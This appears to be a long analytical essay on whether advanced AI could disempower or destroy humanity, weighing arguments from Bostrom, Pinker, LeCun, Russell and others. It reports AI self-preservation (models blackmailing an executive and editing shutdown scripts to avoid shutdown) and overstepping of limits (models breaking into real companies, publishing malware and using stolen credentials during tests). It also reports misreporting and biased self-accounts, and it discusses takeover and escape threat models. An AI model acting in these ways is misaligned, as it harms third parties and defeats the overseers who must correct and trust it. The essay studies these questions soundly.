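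Competition also discourages caution. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and a firm that checks every decision may lose customers to a cheaper rival. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulation can change these incentives, and that self-driving car companies with poor safety records have done badly in the market. The market may punish poor safety less when the people harmed aren't the customers.

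They later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several people who expect much faster progress. In it, both sides agree that AI should not control critical systems, and that AI able to do almost all cognitive work would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They still disagree about how soon such AI will arrive and whether people would withhold power from it.

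### Law and trade

Powerful machines might still restrain one another, because many AIs with different owners and goals would compete, and each would want protection from the rest. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power would not help people if the AIs cooperated against them. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans.

Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*, that people should worry less about what robots want and more about whether they obey the same laws as people. He suggested that someone choosing a country to retire to cares more about whether it protects property than about whether its citizens share their values. Similarly, if robots settled disputes with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned, even after they had no useful skills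 to sell.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals could be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. The first in each pair is the benefit to humans and the second is the benefit to AIs.

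| | AIs stay peaceful | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AIs stay peaceful, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the AIs attack, humans get 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. The AIs face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the peace.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then trade repeatedly, and either side would lose future trade by attacking. Suppose each round leads to another with probability *q*, and any attack ends the peace for good. Peace brings each side 3 per round, for an average total of 3/(1 − *q*) if it lasts. An attack brings the attacker 4 at once and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 4 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Peace is worth more whenever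 *q* is above one third.

This result depends on the losing side being able to fight back. If the AIs could win outright and go on collecting 4 in every round, an attack would be worth 4/(1 − *q*), which is more than peace at any value of *q*. Trade can keep the peace between sides that can hurt each other, but it offers little protection once one side can take what it wants while losing almost nothing. Legal rights could even help AIs reach that point sooner, since an AI that owns property can accumulate resources.

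Trade might not support people even if machines and people stayed at peace. Two sides can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because the stronger side saves time by leaving some work to the weaker. But the weaker side's gain may be too small to live on. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. They could still pull loads, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

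Unlike horses, people own land, companies and computers, and Hanson's argument depends on people keeping this property. Human retirees keep theirs partly because the younger people who run the courts and the police expect to retire one day. Machines would not have this reason to protect human property, because they would not expect to become human. They might still respect it if taking it would undermine the rules that protected their own property, but they could also agree on rules that protected only machines.

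## Whether machines would pursue goals that harm humans

Machines that could overpower people would still need a reason to do so. The comparison with gorillas is weakest here because humans inherited strong drives to survive and compete, whereas companies build and train machines to be useful.

### Intelligence without evolved drives

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accuses people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and argues that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In his account, tyrants and killers got their goals from natural selection in one species of primate, a history no machine shares. Pinker also expects engineers to build safeguards into AI routinely, as they do with table saws.

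The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, argued in the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They wrote that animals evolved a survival instinct because it helped them live and breed, but AI systems never went through natural selection, so people can choose what goals to give them. They also doubt that intelligence and dominance go together among animals. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates.

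Ngo accepts part of this, since he credits human success to a relentless drive as well as to intelligence. A machine with superhuman intelligence but no drive might do nothing until someone asked it a question, so the analogy with humans would fit it poorly.

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" causes some of the confusion because it is used both for an animal's bundle of drives, which are tied to a sense of self and carried into every situation, and for a program's narrow target, which applies in one context. Boudry sees nothing like an animal's drives in any AI system built so far.

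Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI may be undergoing natural selection, according to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*. Competition between companies and between armies spreads the AI systems that help them win, and Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish systems. But the traits that selection favours depend on who is selecting. People bred wolves into dogs by keeping the tame ones, and customers who choose between AI systems may likewise keep the obedient ones. Hendrycks's argument would be stronger if AI systems spread without anyone choosing them.

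Language models might also pick up human drives because they learn from text by people who have those drives. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a study by Perez and colleagues (2023), who gave models questionnaires. Larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Such answers may only imitate what a person would write, but an imitated drive could still do harm if a system acted on it.

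### Different goals, similar means

The best-known reply to Pinker, Zador and LeCun combines two claims that Bostrom set out in 2012. It does not require machines to have evolved drives or anything like them.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips. Pinker's view that goals are separate from intelligence is nearly the same thesis. He infers that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone, and Bostrom adds that it need not care about anyone either. The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not show that developers are likely to build a machine that cares only about paperclips.

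Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom's list of these means includes surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and gaining resources. If so, a machine could resist shutdown or take things people need without any wish to dominate them, much as people have harmed many animals while pursuing other aims.

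In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of a 2019 exchange, Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off. The robot's expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button. It would do the same for any chance above zero, as long as pressing the button didn't lower its score.

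LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards. A penalty of 10 points for harming a person would reduce the value of pressing the button to −9. He added that the robot would have no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee, and that people could build other machines to stop a dangerous one. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they fight back. He compared Russell's solution to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural answer.

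The penalty works for this robot, but it covers only the harms that designers think of. A robot that loses points for hurting people might still lock them out of the kitchen. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook once chose what to show people by maximising clicks and later stopped. Russell took this as proof that companies already get objectives wrong, since a company full of clever people had given a very powerful system the wrong one. The example also supports LeCun, because Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective, although its system had no means of resisting the change and a superintelligence might.

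Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the dispute came down to whether people can make a machine's objective match what they want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1% risk of failure.

### What training leaves open

Russell's robot has a goal that someone wrote down. Developers of a language model reward some behaviours and not others instead of writing down its goals, and the model ends up with whatever tendencies earned the reward.

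The reward may not match what the developers want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives the example of an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head.

A correct reward can also fit more than one goal. Another agent in Thorstad's paper learned to open chests with keys. In training, collecting keys always helped to open chests, so the goals of getting keys and opening chests led to much the same behaviour and reward. In new surroundings with many keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests.

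A more capable system might also behave well during training because it understood that bad behaviour would lead developers to retrain it. It could do so whatever its goals were, and would then earn the same reward as a system that shared the developers' aims.

Thorstad accepts that training produces some misaligned goals but denies that they will be bad enough to threaten humanity. He argues that the agents in examples of such misalignment were very simple, whereas language models have learned from text on nearly every subject, including ethics. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

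This is good evidence that the model understands why the plan is wrong, but weaker evidence about how a model would act, because a model can understand that an action is wrong and still take it. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in a simulated business test and rationalised it, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

### Selection for reproduction and contraception

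Human evolution is also evidence about how goals form. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat natural selection as a training process that rewarded one thing, passing on genes. It produced people who enjoy sex, love their children and like sweet food, because those desires led to more surviving offspring in the conditions of the time, but it did not make people care about passing on genes. People later invented contraception, and many now satisfy those desires while having few children or none.

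Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a process can select very strongly for one result and still create minds that want something else. The difference may stay hidden until those minds gain new options. They expect AI training to give a machine desires that are compatible with good behaviour at first, but that a superintelligence would find unintended ways to satisfy.

Quintin Pope, who rejects evolution as a guide to sudden gains in ability, thinks this comparison fails too. He and Nora Belrose argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that training is far more direct than natural selection. Selection could change only genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself, so it could not correct what a person had come to want. Training adjusts every number in a network according to how that number affects the score. Developers also choose the training examples, whereas selection had no examples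 of contraception to work with because modern methods did not exist. Pope and Belrose think training is better compared to the reward system in a person's own brain, which leads most people to care about their family and friends.

Developers have much more control over a model's training than evolution had over humans. If a model misbehaves in some situation, they can add that situation to its training within weeks. This control is greatest in situations that developers can reproduce. A real chance to escape human control would be as new to a machine as contraception was to people, and developers cannot safely provide one in training. They can simulate one, but a capable model may notice the difference. Human evolution shows that training can produce unintended goals, but it differs too much from machine training to be a good guide to how often that will happen.

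### Whether a superintelligence would reject a bad goal

Some philosophers doubt that a superintelligence would keep a silly or cruel goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control assumes general intelligence, the kind people have. The orthogonality thesis assumes instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. People can think about their goals and change them, and a superintelligence with general intelligence should be able to do so too, so the orthogonality thesis may not apply to it. If it has only instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it should become uncontrollable. The best Go programs, for example, are superhuman at Go but have no information about anything outside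 the game.

Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program far better than any real one. In the usual story, it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it could never work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to suppose that the program could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

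Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could have all of these thoughts but would find no reason to act on some of them. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Protecting ecosystems would almost always produce fewer, so the AI keeps its old goal.

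Häggström allows that an AI might sometimes choose to change its goal. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip-maximising AI agreed to care about ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The paperclip-maximising AI would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Häggström also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that would change the behaviour of any agent clever enough to discover them.

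The reply assumes that a rational agent has reason to protect its current goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require this. Gallow is sceptical of the wider argument but disagrees on this point, finding in *Instrumental Divergence* that rational agents with random desires would be somewhat biased towards keeping them.

Häggström's answer works for a machine with one clear goal. Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger for a machine with many competing values, because it could use some of them to criticise others, as people do. Language models learn from a lot of human moral argument, so they may be closer to this case than to the paperclip machine. But such a machine's conclusions would depend on the values it started with, and training might have given it bad ones. Müller and Cannon also accept that a merely instrumental AI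 could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

### What theorems about power show

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that machines would seek power. The best-known result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who defined power roughly as the ability to reach whatever outcomes one turns out to value. They proved that keeping more options open is better for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes.

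In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room, where it can choose among three others. If four different rewards are randomly assigned to the four outcomes, the highest is in the room 75% of the time. An agent that maximizes reward will therefore avoid shutdown that often, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting sheep in different ways. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room still has three, then by the same reasoning 97% of agents would go to Dreamland. Perhaps they would, in which case people have an easy way to make machines harmless. More plausibly, a clever agent would see that the 97 states are much the same. But then we can't learn much about what agents do by simply counting outcomes, which also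 undermines the conclusion about shutdown.

Thorstad objects more broadly that real agents do not get their values at random. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but this does not mean that he could easily have become one. Belrose and Pope similarly point out that most of the possible neural networks that fit a set of training examples would do badly on new ones, yet the networks that training finds usually do well.

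An argument for existential catastrophe has to show that machines would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it, not just that they would find power useful. Thorstad says he would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. He finds that neither the theorems nor the informal case shows that machines would want power that much.

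Gallow tests the idea differently, by imagining a superintelligence with random desires and asking which choices would be rational for it. He finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, having more choices later and keeping its desires, but no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. For example, if a machine's only aim is to bring someone milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk.

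Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. If one option lets an agent reach every outcome that another does, and more, the agent can do at least as well with the first option whatever its goal. Power is useful in this precise sense. But in most real choices, each option opens up some outcomes and closes off others. Nobody can then tell which option gives the agent more power without knowing its goal, so the theory predicts little.

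The theory that machines would seek power is most informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since such power would let it reach almost any outcome it wanted. This gives people a reason to prevent any system from gaining a decisive lead over everyone else, even if the theory predicts the behaviour of weaker systems poorly. However, Tarsney's result assumes that the agent maximises a single measure of value, and a machine that strongly valued human freedom might turn the power down.

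### Goals that differ slightly from ours

Grace asks how closely a machine's goals would have to match human ones. People's values differ, and few would call it an existential catastrophe if someone else's values determined the future. So there must be a range of acceptable values, and a somewhat misaligned machine's values could still fall within it.

Yudkowsky argues that this range is narrow because human value is "fragile". A machine that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace answers that leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they list human values from memory. AI systems instead learn from examples, and programs that learned to draw faces this way almost never leave out the nose. If machines learned values as well as they learned faces, they might act on those values better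 than people do.

Grace also doubts that machines would pursue goals to extremes. A program could make plans and forecasts, like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without considering every possible way to raise profits, such as manipulating everybody's brains. Many goals are also short-term. A player who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game gathering resources. Customers mostly want help over days or years, so companies may have little incentive to build machines with goals that span centuries.

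The comparison with faces is imperfect because a developer can see whether a picture has a nose, but can check a model's values only through its behaviour. Grace acknowledges that a system that only pretended to share human values during training could have almost any values. Strong optimisation can also turn small errors into large ones. A program that recognises ordinary faces well may give its highest score to an image that looks nothing like a face. Similarly, a machine that searched every possible future for the one it rated highest could choose one far from what humans value. This risk depends largely on whether Grace is right that machines will not search that hard.

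### Experiments with conflicting instructions

Researchers have begun to test how models act when following instructions would stop them from finishing a task or lead to their replacement. In a 2025 study, Lynch and colleagues gave 16 leading models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Instructions not to do such things reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

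*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates this study as only weak evidence of self-preservation. Harmful action was the only way for the model to protect its goal in the scenario, so a model that treated the emails as a puzzle would also have blackmailed the executive. Some models justified their actions by citing the company's interests rather than their own survival. The study also tested sudden crises, which reveal little about whether a model would quietly gather resources over months.

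Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran a test closer to Russell's coffee robot. A model working through simple maths problems received a warning that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model could edit the script that caused the shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that some models did so to finish the problems, in up to 97% of trials even when the instructions explicitly told them not to interfere.

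The models may have been confused, because they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Palisade then added a similar clarification to its tests. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), resistance fell but did not disappear in most models, and Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. Confusion therefore explains some of the resistance but probably not all of it.

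A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems is behaving like the coffee robot in Russell's argument. These results do not show that any model wants to survive, but the argument does not depend on such a desire. The tests posed little danger because the models could only edit a file or send an email within an artificial setting.

### Four break-ins during tests

In 2026, Claude models did real damage outside such a setting. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published an assessment of the models' behaviour that analysed the first three in detail.

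In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a target computer. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Nobody had told the models which systems they were allowed to attack. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code that programmers install from. It needed an email address to open an account there, so it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, then found a free email service. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

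The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation by re-running the model from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the rest of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic at first largely accepted the model's account, but now describes the behaviour as a combination of recklessness and biased reasoning that favoured whatever let the model continue.

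Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed this was part of the exercise, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but this may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's re-runs.

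Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. Mythos 5 may not have been fully open, however, because under later questioning its answers acknowledged possible harm more readily when it was told that no outside observer would see them. Anthropic's assessment leaves out a separate incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported. Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

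Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real case. In the blackmail study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 7% of the time when it stated that it was a test. A model's statements about its surroundings evidently do not reliably predict what it will do.

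Mythos 5 sought money, accounts and passwords as a means to complete its task, roughly as instrumental convergence predicts. But human hackers do the same, the exercise was about hacking, and the model sought nothing beyond what the exercise seemed to require. This behavior falls far short of trying to take control of the world. However, the reassurances from Pinker, Zador and LeCun mainly concern machines that want to dominate people, whereas these models broke into real companies while trying to complete their assigned work.

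## Whether human loss of control would be an existential catastrophe

Machines could come to hold more power than people without causing an existential catastrophe. The harm would depend on what the machines did with their power and whether people could ever take it back.

### Five possible outcomes

| Outcome | Does it meet Bostrom's and Ord's definitions? | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
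| Machines kill everyone deliberately | Yes, unless the machines have a worthwhile future of their own | Nobody is left to recover |
| Everyone dies as a by-product of what machines do | Yes, with the same exception | Nobody is left to recover |
| People survive without control | Yes, if most of humanity's potential is lost | People can't remove or replace the machines |
| People live well under benevolent machines | Disputed | People can't dismiss their guardians |
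| People merge with machines or give way to them | Only if the successors lack what made humanity's future valuable | No unmodified humans remain |

The exception for worthwhile machines exists because Bostrom does not limit "humanity" to the human species. Ord likewise writes in a note to *The Precipice* that the word should include any new kinds of moral agents people create. The death of every human could therefore fall outside both definitions, though it would still be a disaster for the people who died.

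Machines might kill people deliberately to avoid being switched off, or incidentally by covering farmland with power plants or overheating the planet. Either way, killing everyone would be difficult. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in many places and can adapt, so an argument for extinction has to explain why no group would survive, not just show that AI could cause a terrible disaster.

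Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also considers it "far from certain" that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. One reason, which Christiano has put forward, is that a machine with vast resources would need to care only very slightly about people to keep them alive. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that had spread through the solar system could spare the planet while giving up little. Before it spread, however, it would compete with people for land and energy. People who survived but were confined to Earth while machines used everything else would still have lost most of their potential.

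### Losing control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no machine plotted against them. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and shop. The paper argues that a more important reason is that none of these systems can run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

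In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because companies need their work. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose business to those that didn't. Wages would eventually collapse, and companies would have less reason to make things for people.

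Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A ruler who treats them badly enough risks strikes, mutiny or revolution. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police would have much less to fear. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and can therefore pay less attention to its citizens.

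Ideologies that destroyed their followers have also tended to disappear with them, which has limited the harm they could do. If AI systems produced and spread most of a culture, an ideology could flourish even while the people who believed in it suffered.

People would normally use one of these systems to correct another. For example, if workers lost their wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them, and the companies could use their profits to lobby and advertise against the tax.

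Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence but may still grow richer. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the share that serves people fell from 100% to 5%, people would be five times richer but have no say over 95% of what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of potential even if nobody's life gets worse. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford to live. Humanity could then go extinct through ordinary buying and selling, much as the number of horses in America fell once their work was worth less than their feed.

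By the time people wanted to reverse their loss of control, they might have little bargaining power. They couldn't threaten to strike if nobody needed their work, or to rebel if machines could suppress any uprising.

### Whether people would let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects, much as Grace does, that the money workers lost would go to the AIs' owners, not to the AIs. Even if AIs earned wages, competition between easily made copies could push those wages down to the cost of running a computer, and governments could tax whatever was left. More likely, a few owners and officials would become extremely powerful. The essay's guess is that, if developers learn to align AI, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

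This is a strong objection to the claim that nobody would be in charge, but it isn't very reassuring, because permanent control of the world by a small group could itself be an existential catastrophe, as in Greaves's example of a totalitarian regime.

The owners' position also depends on AIs not owning property. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's co-authors expects the assumptions about AI rights to fail first. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property to keep the peace, which would deliberately remove this protection.

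*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and that truthful AI advisers could warn them before they lost control. Being so few, they could probably agree to stop. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubts that advisers would help people who don't want good advice. Someone may prefer not to question a cherished belief, and an AI that respects this preference is doing what its user wants even if the user is ruined.

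In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) suggests that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers, describing many feedback loops that make the problem worse and none that slow it down. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people whom it has displaced. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government can control AI companies and public debate more tightly.

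People probably would resist, but resistance may work only early on. The machine-breakers failed to stop the machines, while the screenwriters won restrictions on AI because studios still needed writers. Differences between countries would help only if countries that kept people in charge could compete with those that didn't. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one despite its enormous oil income, which gives some hope that institutions people build before they lose their bargaining power can survive afterwards.

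### Living under benevolent machines

Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst version of their scenario to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. But some animals live very well under human control, and machines might treat people more like beloved pets.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* more directly defends handing control to machines. It argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so machines that shared our values might govern much better than we do. Refusing to let them could be a grave mistake, like insisting that a ten-year-old make all the big decisions.

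But even a happy dog decides little about its own life, and people have bred dogs for thousands of years to suit human tastes. A guardian with similar power over people could gradually change them to like being looked after, and their contentment would then be poor evidence that they had a good future.

Kulveit and colleagues also offer a human comparison. Many Indigenous artists in North America use modern tools to make more elaborate work than before and reach a wider audience, yet their cultures remain marginal within states that other people dominate. So a culture can do well in some ways but have little influence over the society around it.

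Whether benevolent guardianship would meet Bostrom's and Ord's definitions depends on how much of humanity's potential lies in governing itself. People with excellent health, great knowledge and very long lives would arguably have achieved most of humanity's potential. Someone who values self-government above these would disagree, and neither definition settles the matter.

It also matters whether people could take back the power they delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts delegation as permanent disempowerment only once people have no realistic way to recover their influence. A ten-year-old eventually grows up and takes over from the adults. Machines might promise to step aside in the same way, but people who had handed over their power couldn't make them keep that promise.

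### Machines as humanity's heirs

Some researchers would welcome machine successors. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would carry on its culture as children do. He also imagined a robot surgeon that replaced a living brain with a computer simulation one layer at a time, so that people could themselves become machines. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), argued in a 2023 talk that AI would inevitably succeed humans and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it.

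This view has some merit. Parents don't expect to control their great-grandchildren, and humans living ten thousand years from now would probably seem strange to us even without AI. Machines could also live in places where humans can't, such as deep space. If they were as capable of friendship, curiosity and happiness as people are, it would be hard to explain why the future needs to belong to our species.

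But children get their capacity for such things from their parents' biology, and machines might not have it. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* of a society full of technological marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them. It might look just like a flourishing civilisation from the outside. Conscious machines could also have worthless goals, such as making paperclips forever. Even if the machines were excellent heirs, that would not justify killing the people they replaced.

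Merging with machines may be less safe than it seems, because a series of small, voluntary improvements might remove what people had hoped to preserve. People could stop if they noticed something going wrong, but they might not be able to tell whether consciousness had been lost, since a good simulation of a person would claim to be conscious whether or not it was. Competition could also push people to replace any human part that slowed them down.

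*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) considers what people would owe to conscious machines. Klotz draws on philosophers who compare the makers of such machines to parents and argue that they have a duty to give the machines good lives. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has gone further and called for a ban until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because it could produce suffering on a vast scale. A future full of suffering machines might be worse than one with no conscious beings.

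There is no accepted test for consciousness in machines. Because human extinction would be irreversible, this uncertainty is a strong reason not to hand the future to machines yet, even for someone who would welcome worthy successors.

### Whether intelligence endangers its owners

Even good successors might not last. Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, through four mass extinctions, without endangering themselves. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and has already built nuclear weapons. Klotz also cites research finding that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

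Klotz calls this the "existential risk paradox" and does not think it depends on misaligned goals. Anything clever enough to reshape its environment can cause changes it doesn't foresee, so even a well-aligned superintelligence would face this problem. It might also develop dangerous technology much faster than humans did.

The evolutionary evidence for this is weak. Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, so their survival is not directly comparable to that of *Homo sapiens*, a single species. Klotz acknowledges survivorship bias, and trilobites, which were no cleverer than horseshoe crabs, all died out. Intelligence may not be uniquely dangerous either. Some geologists think that cyanobacteria, an early form of life, nearly froze the planet by releasing oxygen that destroyed a warming gas.

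Intelligence also lets a species protect itself in ways that crabs cannot. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, a first step towards preventing the kind of impact that killed the large dinosaurs. Klotz considers such protection the best objection to the paradox, but answers that people have created dangers faster than they have learned to control them. That may be true of the past century, but a superintelligence could speed up both the creation of dangers and the development of ways to control them. Klotz gives a good reason not to assume that alignment would make AI safe, but does not show that an aligned AI would be unsafe.

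### The cost of waiting

If intelligence is dangerous, people are in danger even without AI, because they could still fight a nuclear war or create a deadly virus. A superintelligence might help prevent both. It might also cure diseases that kill people every day, so delaying it could lead to more deaths.

Bostrom makes this case in his 2026 paper. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with a fatal illness who must decide whether to have risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose a successful superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, while people alive now can expect to live about 40 more on average. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy whenever

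(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if *x* is below about 97%.

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. The table shows the optimal wait in Bostrom's model, with figures from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. They assume that people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it. The last column follows from the same assumptions and applies only where waiting is optimal.

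| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 29 years | 37% |
| 10% | None | 2.6 years | 11 years | 15% |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |

These reductions are proportional, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18%. Once the risk has fallen to 15%, another year of work would lower it by only about 1.5 percentage points, while about 2.5% of people would die of other causes that year. Under the model, launching is therefore better than waiting, despite a 15% chance that everyone dies.

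Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they can study. He therefore favours developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could push research into secret military programmes. It could also let computing power build up, so that progress would be explosive when the pause ended. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

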